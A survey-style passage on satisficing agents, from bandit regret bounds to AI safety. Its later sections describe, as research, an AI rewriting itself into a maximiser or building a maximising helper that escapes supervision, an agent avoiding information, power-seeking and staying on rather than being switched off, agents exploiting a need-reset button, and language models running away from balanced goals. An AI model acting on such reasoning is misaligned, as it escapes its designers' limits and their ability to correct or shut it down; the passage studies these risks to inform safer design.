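In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that if a learner does well in every bandit problem of a given kind, its regret against the best option must grow at least in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds. However good one option looks, another may be better but have given unusually low rewards so far by chance, so the learner can never stop trying the others occasionally.

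A satisficer only needs to know that its current option is good enough. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) argued that a satisficer's regret could stay bounded if it accepted less than complete certainty. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2023) proves that satisficing regret can stay below a constant, however long the satisficer runs, whenever some option meets the threshold. If none does, the satisficer still gets the usual logarithmic regret against the best option.

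Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, extend this to problems with infinitely many options, such as setting a price. Their method, SELECT, works in rounds:

- It runs an ordinary optimising learner for a while and picks one of the options tried, at random.
- It tries that option a fixed number of times.
- It then keeps using the option for as long as a cautious estimate of its average, the lower confidence bound, stays above the threshold. If the bound falls below the threshold, a new round begins.

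Continued monitoring is essential because a learner that tested for a while and then committed permanently would have a small chance of being stuck with a bad option, and its expected regret would grow in proportion to T.

For a finite set of options, the constant expected regret is roughly proportional to the number of options divided by the gap between the best average and the threshold, so it is large when the threshold is just below the best average. Feng and colleagues also show that a satisficer can combine constant expected regret with a very small chance of a disastrous total. Learners with logarithmic regret against the best option can't make that chance comparably small.

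In practice, the advantage over an optimiser may be small. Suppose the robot doesn't know that its routes average 10, 8 and 6 deliveries an hour, and that hourly totals vary with a standard deviation of 4. Setting aside start-up effects, the Lai–Robbins formula gives these figures for a million hours:

| Learner | Shortfall from the best route | Shortfall from 7 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient optimiser | about 330 deliveries | about 28 deliveries |
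| Satisficer that settles on route B | about 2 million deliveries | a constant, however long it runs |

The optimiser falls 28 deliveries short of the user's threshold in more than a century of operation, but makes about 2 million more deliveries than the satisficer. Constant satisficing regret matters more when each failure is serious. An optimiser never entirely stops trying options it believes are bad, and even 28 trials are too many if each one injures someone.

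The result extends to some harder settings. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) proves constant satisficing regret for learners with limited resources if the threshold is attainable. In *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023) prove that a lenient form of regret grows more slowly than the number of trials if the learner's conditions differ from the expected ones by only a limited amount.

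*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) proves, however, that constant regret is generally impossible if the options' averages change even once without warning. If the averages stay fixed within each of L periods, and L is at least 2, the lowest achievable satisficing regret is proportional to L · log T.

Old evidence may no longer apply after a change, so the learner must keep checking whether its option is still good enough. If it reacts to every short run of bad luck, it switches needlessly, but if it waits for strong evidence, it falls short for longer after a real change. Regret is again constant if some option meets the threshold throughout and no acceptable option ever becomes unacceptable. Even the logarithmic result is better than what optimisers can guarantee here, since their regret grows roughly like √(LT),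 although it is measured against the current best option, which is a harder benchmark.

### When the threshold is out of reach

A satisficer that never finds an acceptable option may go on searching forever. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study this in a rule that gives each option the score

(share of trials so far) × (average reward so far − threshold)

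and always chooses the option with the highest score. If an option exceeds the threshold, using it more raises its score, so the learner tends to stay with it. If every option falls short, using one more lowers its score, so the learner moves on to another.

If no option can reach the threshold, the scores even out and each option's share of trials becomes inversely proportional to its shortfall. Suppose two routes succeed 80 and 50 percent of the time and the threshold is 100 percent. The shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.5, so the learner continues to use the worse route two-sevenths of the time indefinitely. In simulations with eight options and a threshold of 1.0, Shinriki and colleagues found that regret against the best option grew in proportion to time.

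In another version, the learner lowers its threshold as evidence accumulates. The threshold stays above the best average found so far, by an amount that shrinks as the other options become less likely to be better. This greatly reduced regret in the simulations, but the known proof of bounded regret applies only to a fixed threshold.

Unlike this rule, some satisficing algorithms don't search endlessly when no option is good enough. In that case, SELECT keeps the regret guarantee of the optimising learner inside it. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026), which concerns wireless networks, similarly proves a bound proportional to (log T)² for an unattainable target. But both fallbacks work by optimising, so a user who set a threshold to avoid optimisation should choose another fallback in advance, such as having the controller stop and ask.

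### Goals that no amount of data can settle

The threshold in a bandit problem concerns an average, which a learner can estimate, but goals in linear temporal logic (LTL) are harder. Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in 2022 that a finite-sample guarantee is possible only for LTL formulas that are always settled within a fixed number of steps, which rules out most LTL goals. Such a guarantee would state that, after a number of trials fixed in advance, the learner's controller is probably close to the best. The number may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the unknown probabilities.

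Suppose a robot instructed to "never enter an occupied aisle" has to choose one of two aisles and use it forever. Nobody ever enters the first, while in the second someone steps in front of the robot with probability p at each step. Over an endless run, the first aisle satisfies the instruction with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, however small p is. But if p is one in a billion, a million trial steps will almost certainly show no difference between them. No fixed number of trial steps is enough for every p, because p could always be smaller.

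Discounted reward doesn't have this problem. If the robot earns 1 per step until a violation and γ is 0.99, either corridor is worth about 100, and the one-in-a-billion risk lowers the total by only 0.00001. A learner that can't tell the corridors apart loses almost no reward by choosing the wrong one. The drawback is that the discounted objective is learnable partly because it gives late accidents so little weight. A violation after 1,000 steps counts for less than one ten-thousandth as much as an immediate one.

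The difficulty comes from the goal, not from whether the controller optimises or satisfices. An optimiser faces it when maximising the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, and a satisficer avoids it when its threshold is for discounted reward. The result can seem to favour optimisers because they usually maximise discounted reward, while satisficers often have LTL constraints.

Designers can get around this in several ways. They can add a deadline, so that the rule applies for one shift instead of forever. They can also supply knowledge that the data lack, such as a minimum probability for every possible event. If that minimum is 0.001, 3,000 trials without a particular event show with 95 percent confidence that it is impossible. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, recommends a discounted version of temporal logic, which keeps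 much of LTL's expressiveness and does allow finite-sample guarantees. Delgrange adds that researchers have largely overlooked this version.

### What a capable agent must know

Many learning systems have no explicit world model and learn only which actions work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must still have learned a world model, in the sense that an observer can work out the transition probabilities from its choices.

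Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps in order, such as reaching one place and then another. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The environment is finite and fully visible, its probabilities don't change, and every state is reachable from every other. An observer can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

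√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might have to drive forward 100 times and meet a person either at most k times or more than k times, with its first action showing which goal it is attempting. A competent agent attempts the more likely goal, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability of meeting someone.

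If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error bound for a probability of 0.1 is about 0.045, which is fairly accurate. For the 0.002 chance of going straight from driving to a violation, the error bound is about 0.0067, more than three times the probability. To reach the accuracy of 0.00047 that the warehouse guarantee needed, the agent would have to be competent at goals with about 20,000 steps. General competence therefore doesn't imply accurate knowledge of rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

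The theorem also applies to satisficers. An agent that settles for half the best possible probability of success on every goal has a δ of 0.5, and its choices still reveal a model. But an agent with only one task may not need a model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned the transition probabilities at all.

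### World models that software can check

If capable agents learn world models anyway, designers would like those models to be ones a verifier can use. Delgrange proposes agents that learn a model, measure how reliable it is in each region and check their behaviour against a specification as they learn. In one example, a delivery robot trained in a main corridor discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

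Safe policy improvement already does part of what this proposal describes. The learner keeps every model that is consistent with its data and changes its controller only if the change is an improvement in all of them. This is robust planning over a set of models that shrinks as data arrive. Delgrange notes that the method needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general environments, so the larger proposal remains a research agenda.

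In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the world model as a program. Their software, OpenWorld, accepts the program only if it runs without errors and preserves stated invariants, such as a queue's length never being negative. A second language model can also review the program.

The tests used three small worlds with known rules, including a hospital queue. The accepted programs predicted all 24 test sequences of 20 steps exactly. A language model that predicted one step at a time got through none of the 24 without an error. Small errors compound quickly, since a predictor that is right on 95 percent of steps gets through 20 steps without a mistake only 36 percent of the time.

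However, the checks establish that a program respects its invariants, not that its rules are correct. When Schwoebel and colleagues used a weak language model to write the programs, every program passed the checks, but none was right in all the cases its rules covered. The method also requires someone to state the rules of the world. For the warehouse robot, a program could track routes, parcels and batteries exactly, but the chance that someone steps into an aisle would still have to come from data.

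## Whether a satisficing agent stays one, and whether it seeks power

All these guarantees assume that the controller keeps its choice rule. A warehouse robot that can only steer and brake cannot change its rule, but an agent that can write and run programs could rewrite itself or build another agent to do its work.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has an easy way to meet its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. His satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. The argument has four steps:

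- A maximiser achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, because it always takes the best available action and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
- If some plan meets the threshold, becoming a maximiser meets it too, since the maximiser could carry out that plan or a better one.
- The satisficer's rule accepts anything that meets the threshold, so it accepts becoming a maximiser.
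- The plan may be complicated and the rewrite simple, so an agent looking for an easy way to meet the threshold may find the rewrite first.

Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to ban every way of handing control to a maximiser. Suppose the warehouse robot must make at least 7 deliveries an hour and can hand control to a program that maximises deliveries. The program would take route A and make 10, so the handover meets the robot's requirement.

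The argument depends on the satisficer's threshold applying to the same quantity that the maximiser maximises. A reader of Armstrong's post described a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so a satisficer that requires 9 expected paperclips accepts the gamble. An agent whose utility stops rising at 9 paperclips would consider the gamble almost worthless, and shouldn't hand control to a paperclip maximiser that would take it. But this agent is an expected-utility maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it may take extreme measures to make its 9 paperclips slightly more certain.

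Another reader described a case where the satisficer has to change itself. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is ½·8 + ½·9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

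Sally could avoid the rewrite by choosing a whole plan in advance and sticking to it. Dima and colleagues' algorithm does something similar, since it would give her an aspiration of 10 after a win. She would still act as a maximiser in this game because the best any plan can achieve is 9. A threshold of 8.5 would remove the pressure.

An agent that can't edit its own code might build a maximising helper instead. Readers of the post worried that the helper could keep gathering resources after the satisficer reached its threshold and stopped supervising it.

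### What could prevent the change

A rule that permits an action gives no reason to take it. If the robot already meets its threshold on route B, both staying as it is and handing over are acceptable. Armstrong replies that staying a satisficer may not meet the threshold by itself, because if it did, the agent would be content to do nothing. This is true of an agent that hasn't yet found an acceptable plan. Once it has found several, whether it stays a satisficer depends on how it chooses among them.

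A satisficer that takes the first acceptable plan it finds may well rewrite itself as a maximiser if that rewrite is easy to find. If human operators would hand over to a maximiser in at most one in a million decisions, whatever the situation, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses their behaviour as its base distribution would do so in at most one in 100,000.

Even a small probability of a rewrite can matter, because the change is hard to reverse. A maximiser has no reason to become a satisficer again, since this could only lower its expected utility. The chance that a rewrite has happened therefore accumulates over many decisions, as route B's risk does over many runs. For the quantilizer, this chance is at most 1 percent after 1,000 decisions.

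The designer can also write a constraint that covers successors. If the robot's risk limit of 0.005 applies to everything its decisions lead to, the handover violates it, because the program would take route A at a risk of 0.02. If the limit applies only to runs where the robot itself is driving, the handover is allowed. The broader limit works only if the robot's world model correctly predicts what the successor will do, which is difficult when the successor is more capable than the robot. The designer can more easily exclude self-modification from the permitted actions and enforce this from outside, but an agent that may run any program has many indirect ways to build a successor.

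A threshold with an upper limit rules out some forms of maximising. *Agents that don't become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) considers agents that keep expected utility within a band. A robot that must average between 6.5 and 7.5 deliveries an hour can't simply hand control to a program that makes 10. But it could do so on 70 percent of runs and do nothing on the rest, for an average of 7. Armstrong recognises this weakness and concludes that the band is no real improvement on an ordinary threshold.

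A band can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose the agent has to keep its expected utility between 4 and 6, and a report will reveal whether the true utility is 0 or 10, which are equally likely. Its expected utility is 5 if it doesn't read the report and either 0 or 10 if it does, so it does better by its own rule if it doesn't read the report.

### Money pumps

There is a more general argument that satisficers won't stay satisficers. If an agent violates the axioms of expected utility, someone may be able to offer it a money pump, which is a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off whatever happens. A capable agent, or its designer, would presumably remove this weakness, which would make the agent an expected-utility maximiser.

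The risk limit violated the independence axiom, and a money pump can exploit that violation. Suppose the manager will send the robot down route C on 80 percent of runs and let it use a booked route on the rest. The robot has booked route B, and each change of booking reduces its deliveries by 0.1 an hour. The user wants an average of at least 6.5 deliveries an hour and a risk of at most 0.005. The robot rechecks both limits whenever it learns something new.

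| Situation | Deliveries an hour | Risk | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run, B booked | 0.8·6 + 0.2·8 = 6.4 | 0.0002 | pays to book A, since 6.4 is too low |
| Before the run, A booked | 0.8·6 + 0.2·10 − 0.1 = 6.7 | 0.004 | keeps A, since both limits are met |
| The manager requires C | 6 − 0.1 = 5.9 | 0 | takes C |
| The manager allows the booked route | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 | 0.02 | pays to book B again, since A is too risky |
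| After the second change | 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 | 0.001 | takes B |

If the robot had kept its original booking, it would have made 6 deliveries an hour on route C or 8 on route B. Instead it makes 5.9 or 7.8, so it does worse in both cases.

The same trades work on an agent that maximises deliveries within the risk limit, but not on a satisficer whose current option already meets its threshold. With a threshold of 6, for example, the robot would have kept its booking for B. A fixed threshold on the final result also limits the damage from other trades. A satisficer with a threshold of 7 may accept trades that take it from 10 deliveries down to 7, but no further. A satisficer that accepts any trade in which it loses less than 0.1 has no limit on its total loss, because there can be any number of trades.

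A robot that remembers its past choices can escape the pump by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. When it paid to book A, it turned down a version of B with no charges, so the rule now prevents it from choosing B with two charges. It therefore stays with A and gets the planned 6.7 an hour at an overall risk of 0.004.

The people in the aisles may object to this, because once the manager allows route A, the risk on that run is 0.02. The user has to decide whether the limit applies to the plan as a whole or at every moment. If it applies at every moment, the robot can look ahead and avoid a switch it would later reverse. It predicts that it would change back to B, so booking A would give it 0.8·5.9 + 0.2·7.8 = 6.28 deliveries an hour. This is worse than the 6.4 it already has, so it keeps its booking and reports that it can't meet the threshold.

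Satisficers can therefore avoid this pump without becoming maximisers of deliveries. Even an agent that satisfies every axiom doesn't have to maximise deliveries, or anything else about the state of the warehouse, because the axioms don't determine what counts as an outcome. An outcome can be a whole run, including the agent's own actions. For any controller that doesn't randomise, we can assign a utility of 1 to runs in which it takes exactly the actions it would have taken anyway, and 0 to all others. The controller then maximises expected utility, however it behaves.

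A more useful utility function might count deliveries up to 7 an hour but give zero to any run in which the robot enters an aisle without checking it. Because this function penalises only the robot's own unchecked entries, the robot would not gain by locking people out of the warehouse, as it might if its goal were to minimise accidents of every kind. The function would still need to cover successors, since a helper's entries do not count as the robot's own.

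This reply refutes the claim that coherent agents must try to control as much of the world as possible. But it offers little reassurance about any particular agent, because a description that fits every controller can't be used to predict what one of them will do, which depends on how people build and train it.

### Keeping options open

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use "power" to mean the ability to reach many different outcomes. They vary a decision rule's goals and count how often it chooses to keep this ability.

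Their theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger one. It covers all the versions of any utility function that result from shuffling its values among the outcomes. A rule is retargetable n times if every version that makes it favour the small set can be matched with n versions that make it favour the large set, with no version used twice. At least n times as many versions therefore make such a rule favour the large set as make it favour the small one.

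Turner and Tadepalli's example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Let the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser chooses the outcome worth 10, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives |
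|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | | | **67%** | **67%** |

The maximiser favours survival in four of the six versions and death in the other two. The satisficer favours survival in two and has no preference in the other four. A quantilizer that picks from the top two-thirds of a uniform base distribution behaves exactly like this satisficer.

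The averages are equal because all these rules depend only on utilities. Over all six versions, each outcome is equally likely to be chosen, and two of the three require survival. With 1,000 kinds of fruit instead of two, both averages would be 1,000/1,001. A threshold therefore makes the agent's behaviour less extreme for a given goal, but doesn't reduce its average tendency to keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli prove the theorem for every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, provided the large set contains n copies of the small one.

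However, an agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random would also survive two-thirds of the time. The theorem shows that most outcomes require survival, not that an agent has a motive to survive. The theorem also weights every shuffled version of a goal equally, whereas designers choose goals deliberately and test the results. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

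The theorem also requires the agent to have some competence, because an agent can't choose outcomes it can't reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN never found its way out of the first room, so no change to the rewards for items could make it leave. A better explorer could learn to leave whenever the valuable items were elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to seek power to grow as training methods improve.

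### Choosing the safest acceptable plan

Dima and colleagues propose using safety criteria to choose among acceptable plans. One such criterion could be how much power a plan gives the agent. The choice then depends on more than expected utility, so the result for utility-based rules no longer applies.

The Pac-Man example shows how much this helps. Suppose death represents an AI system allowing people to switch it off, and the satisficer always picks the acceptable outcome that leaves it the least power. With a threshold of 3, being switched off is acceptable in four of the six versions. The agent chooses it in all four, so it now stays on only a third of the time. If the criterion instead makes the agent nine times as likely to choose being switched off as the acceptable alternative, it stays on 40 percent of the time.

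With a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable, so the safety criterion can't affect the choice. The agent behaves like the maximiser and stays on two-thirds of the time. Safety criteria therefore remove the theorem's premise only if a low-power option meets the threshold. A robot that must make 7 deliveries an hour all night can't meet its threshold if someone switches it off at midnight, however cautiously it chooses among the remaining plans. The user could solve this by counting a run as successful if a person ends it.

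The agent also needs a good measure of power. Counting every state it could reach is impractical in a large environment, and an approximation may miss some forms of influence. Dima and colleagues' warning against minimising an imperfect safety measure applies here too.

### Systems trained or told to satisfice

An agent built as a satisficer applies its threshold in code. A trained neural network may not contain such a rule, even if its designers rewarded it for satisficing or told it to satisfice. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards change a network during training but don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. The same is true of a reward with an upper limit.

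Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether limiting a reward stops an agent from exploiting it. Agents in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, for a reward of up to 1. They also had three "needs", which grew over time and could be relieved by exploring, picking up objects and opening doors. D measures the size of these needs and starts at 0.75. At each step, the reward for relief is the amount by which D falls. These rewards add up to the starting value of D minus its final value, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 from relief.

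Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset all their needs to zero. Training produced an agent that solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the button reduced the number of successful runs from 20 out of 20 to zero.

The limit on reward held throughout, and the agents had no good reason to abandon the task. In all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the button once or twice and still reaching the goal, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. Their actions stayed close to random, which suggests that they failed to learn the task rather than learned to prefer the button.

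A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small. The agents were small and trained from scratch, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems, but the results show that a property proved of a reward function may not hold for an agent trained on it.

Language models can receive a bounded goal as an instruction. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave four simple text tasks to GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024. Each model attempted each task 10 times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step, the model received the rules, the full history and separate scores for each objective.

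In one task, each model had to keep a quantity near a target of 100 while it rose and fell at random. The model could add to the quantity or wait. Both models mostly succeeded. When they had to do this for two independent quantities, both sometimes kept one near its target and drove the other far above its own. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 5 more each time it raised the second quantity, until it was adding 325 in a single step. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target, and the other finished 3 above.

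In another task, the model divided 10 units between two objectives at each step. Both objectives had diminishing returns, and the model lost reward if their totals became unbalanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split but gave all 10 units to the first objective from step 11 onwards. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By the task's formulas, the penalty for imbalance at the last step alone was about 460, more than the model had earned from both objectives over the whole run.

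Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisers. The comparison fits the behaviour, but an optimiser pursuing the stated rewards would have kept the totals balanced. They also suggest that the models may have been imitating their own earlier actions, and the steady increases of 5 fit that explanation well. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a summary of the same work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that a model rarely recovered once it had started to fail. An explicit reminder to balance the objectives helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

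It is less clear how often such failures occur, because the paper gives examples instead of overall failure rates, and some runs succeeded from start to finish. Newer models may do better. Agents can also drift from their instructions in other long tasks. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift in language-model agents that spent a period working towards an intermediate goal. The longer they did so, the further their stated goals departed from those in their original instructions.

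A few lines of code would have prevented the runaway quantities. If a controller adds only the amount by which each quantity falls short of 100, its own actions can never push either one above the target, although random variation could still do so. The same rule could serve as a shield for a language model by reducing any larger amount the model proposes.
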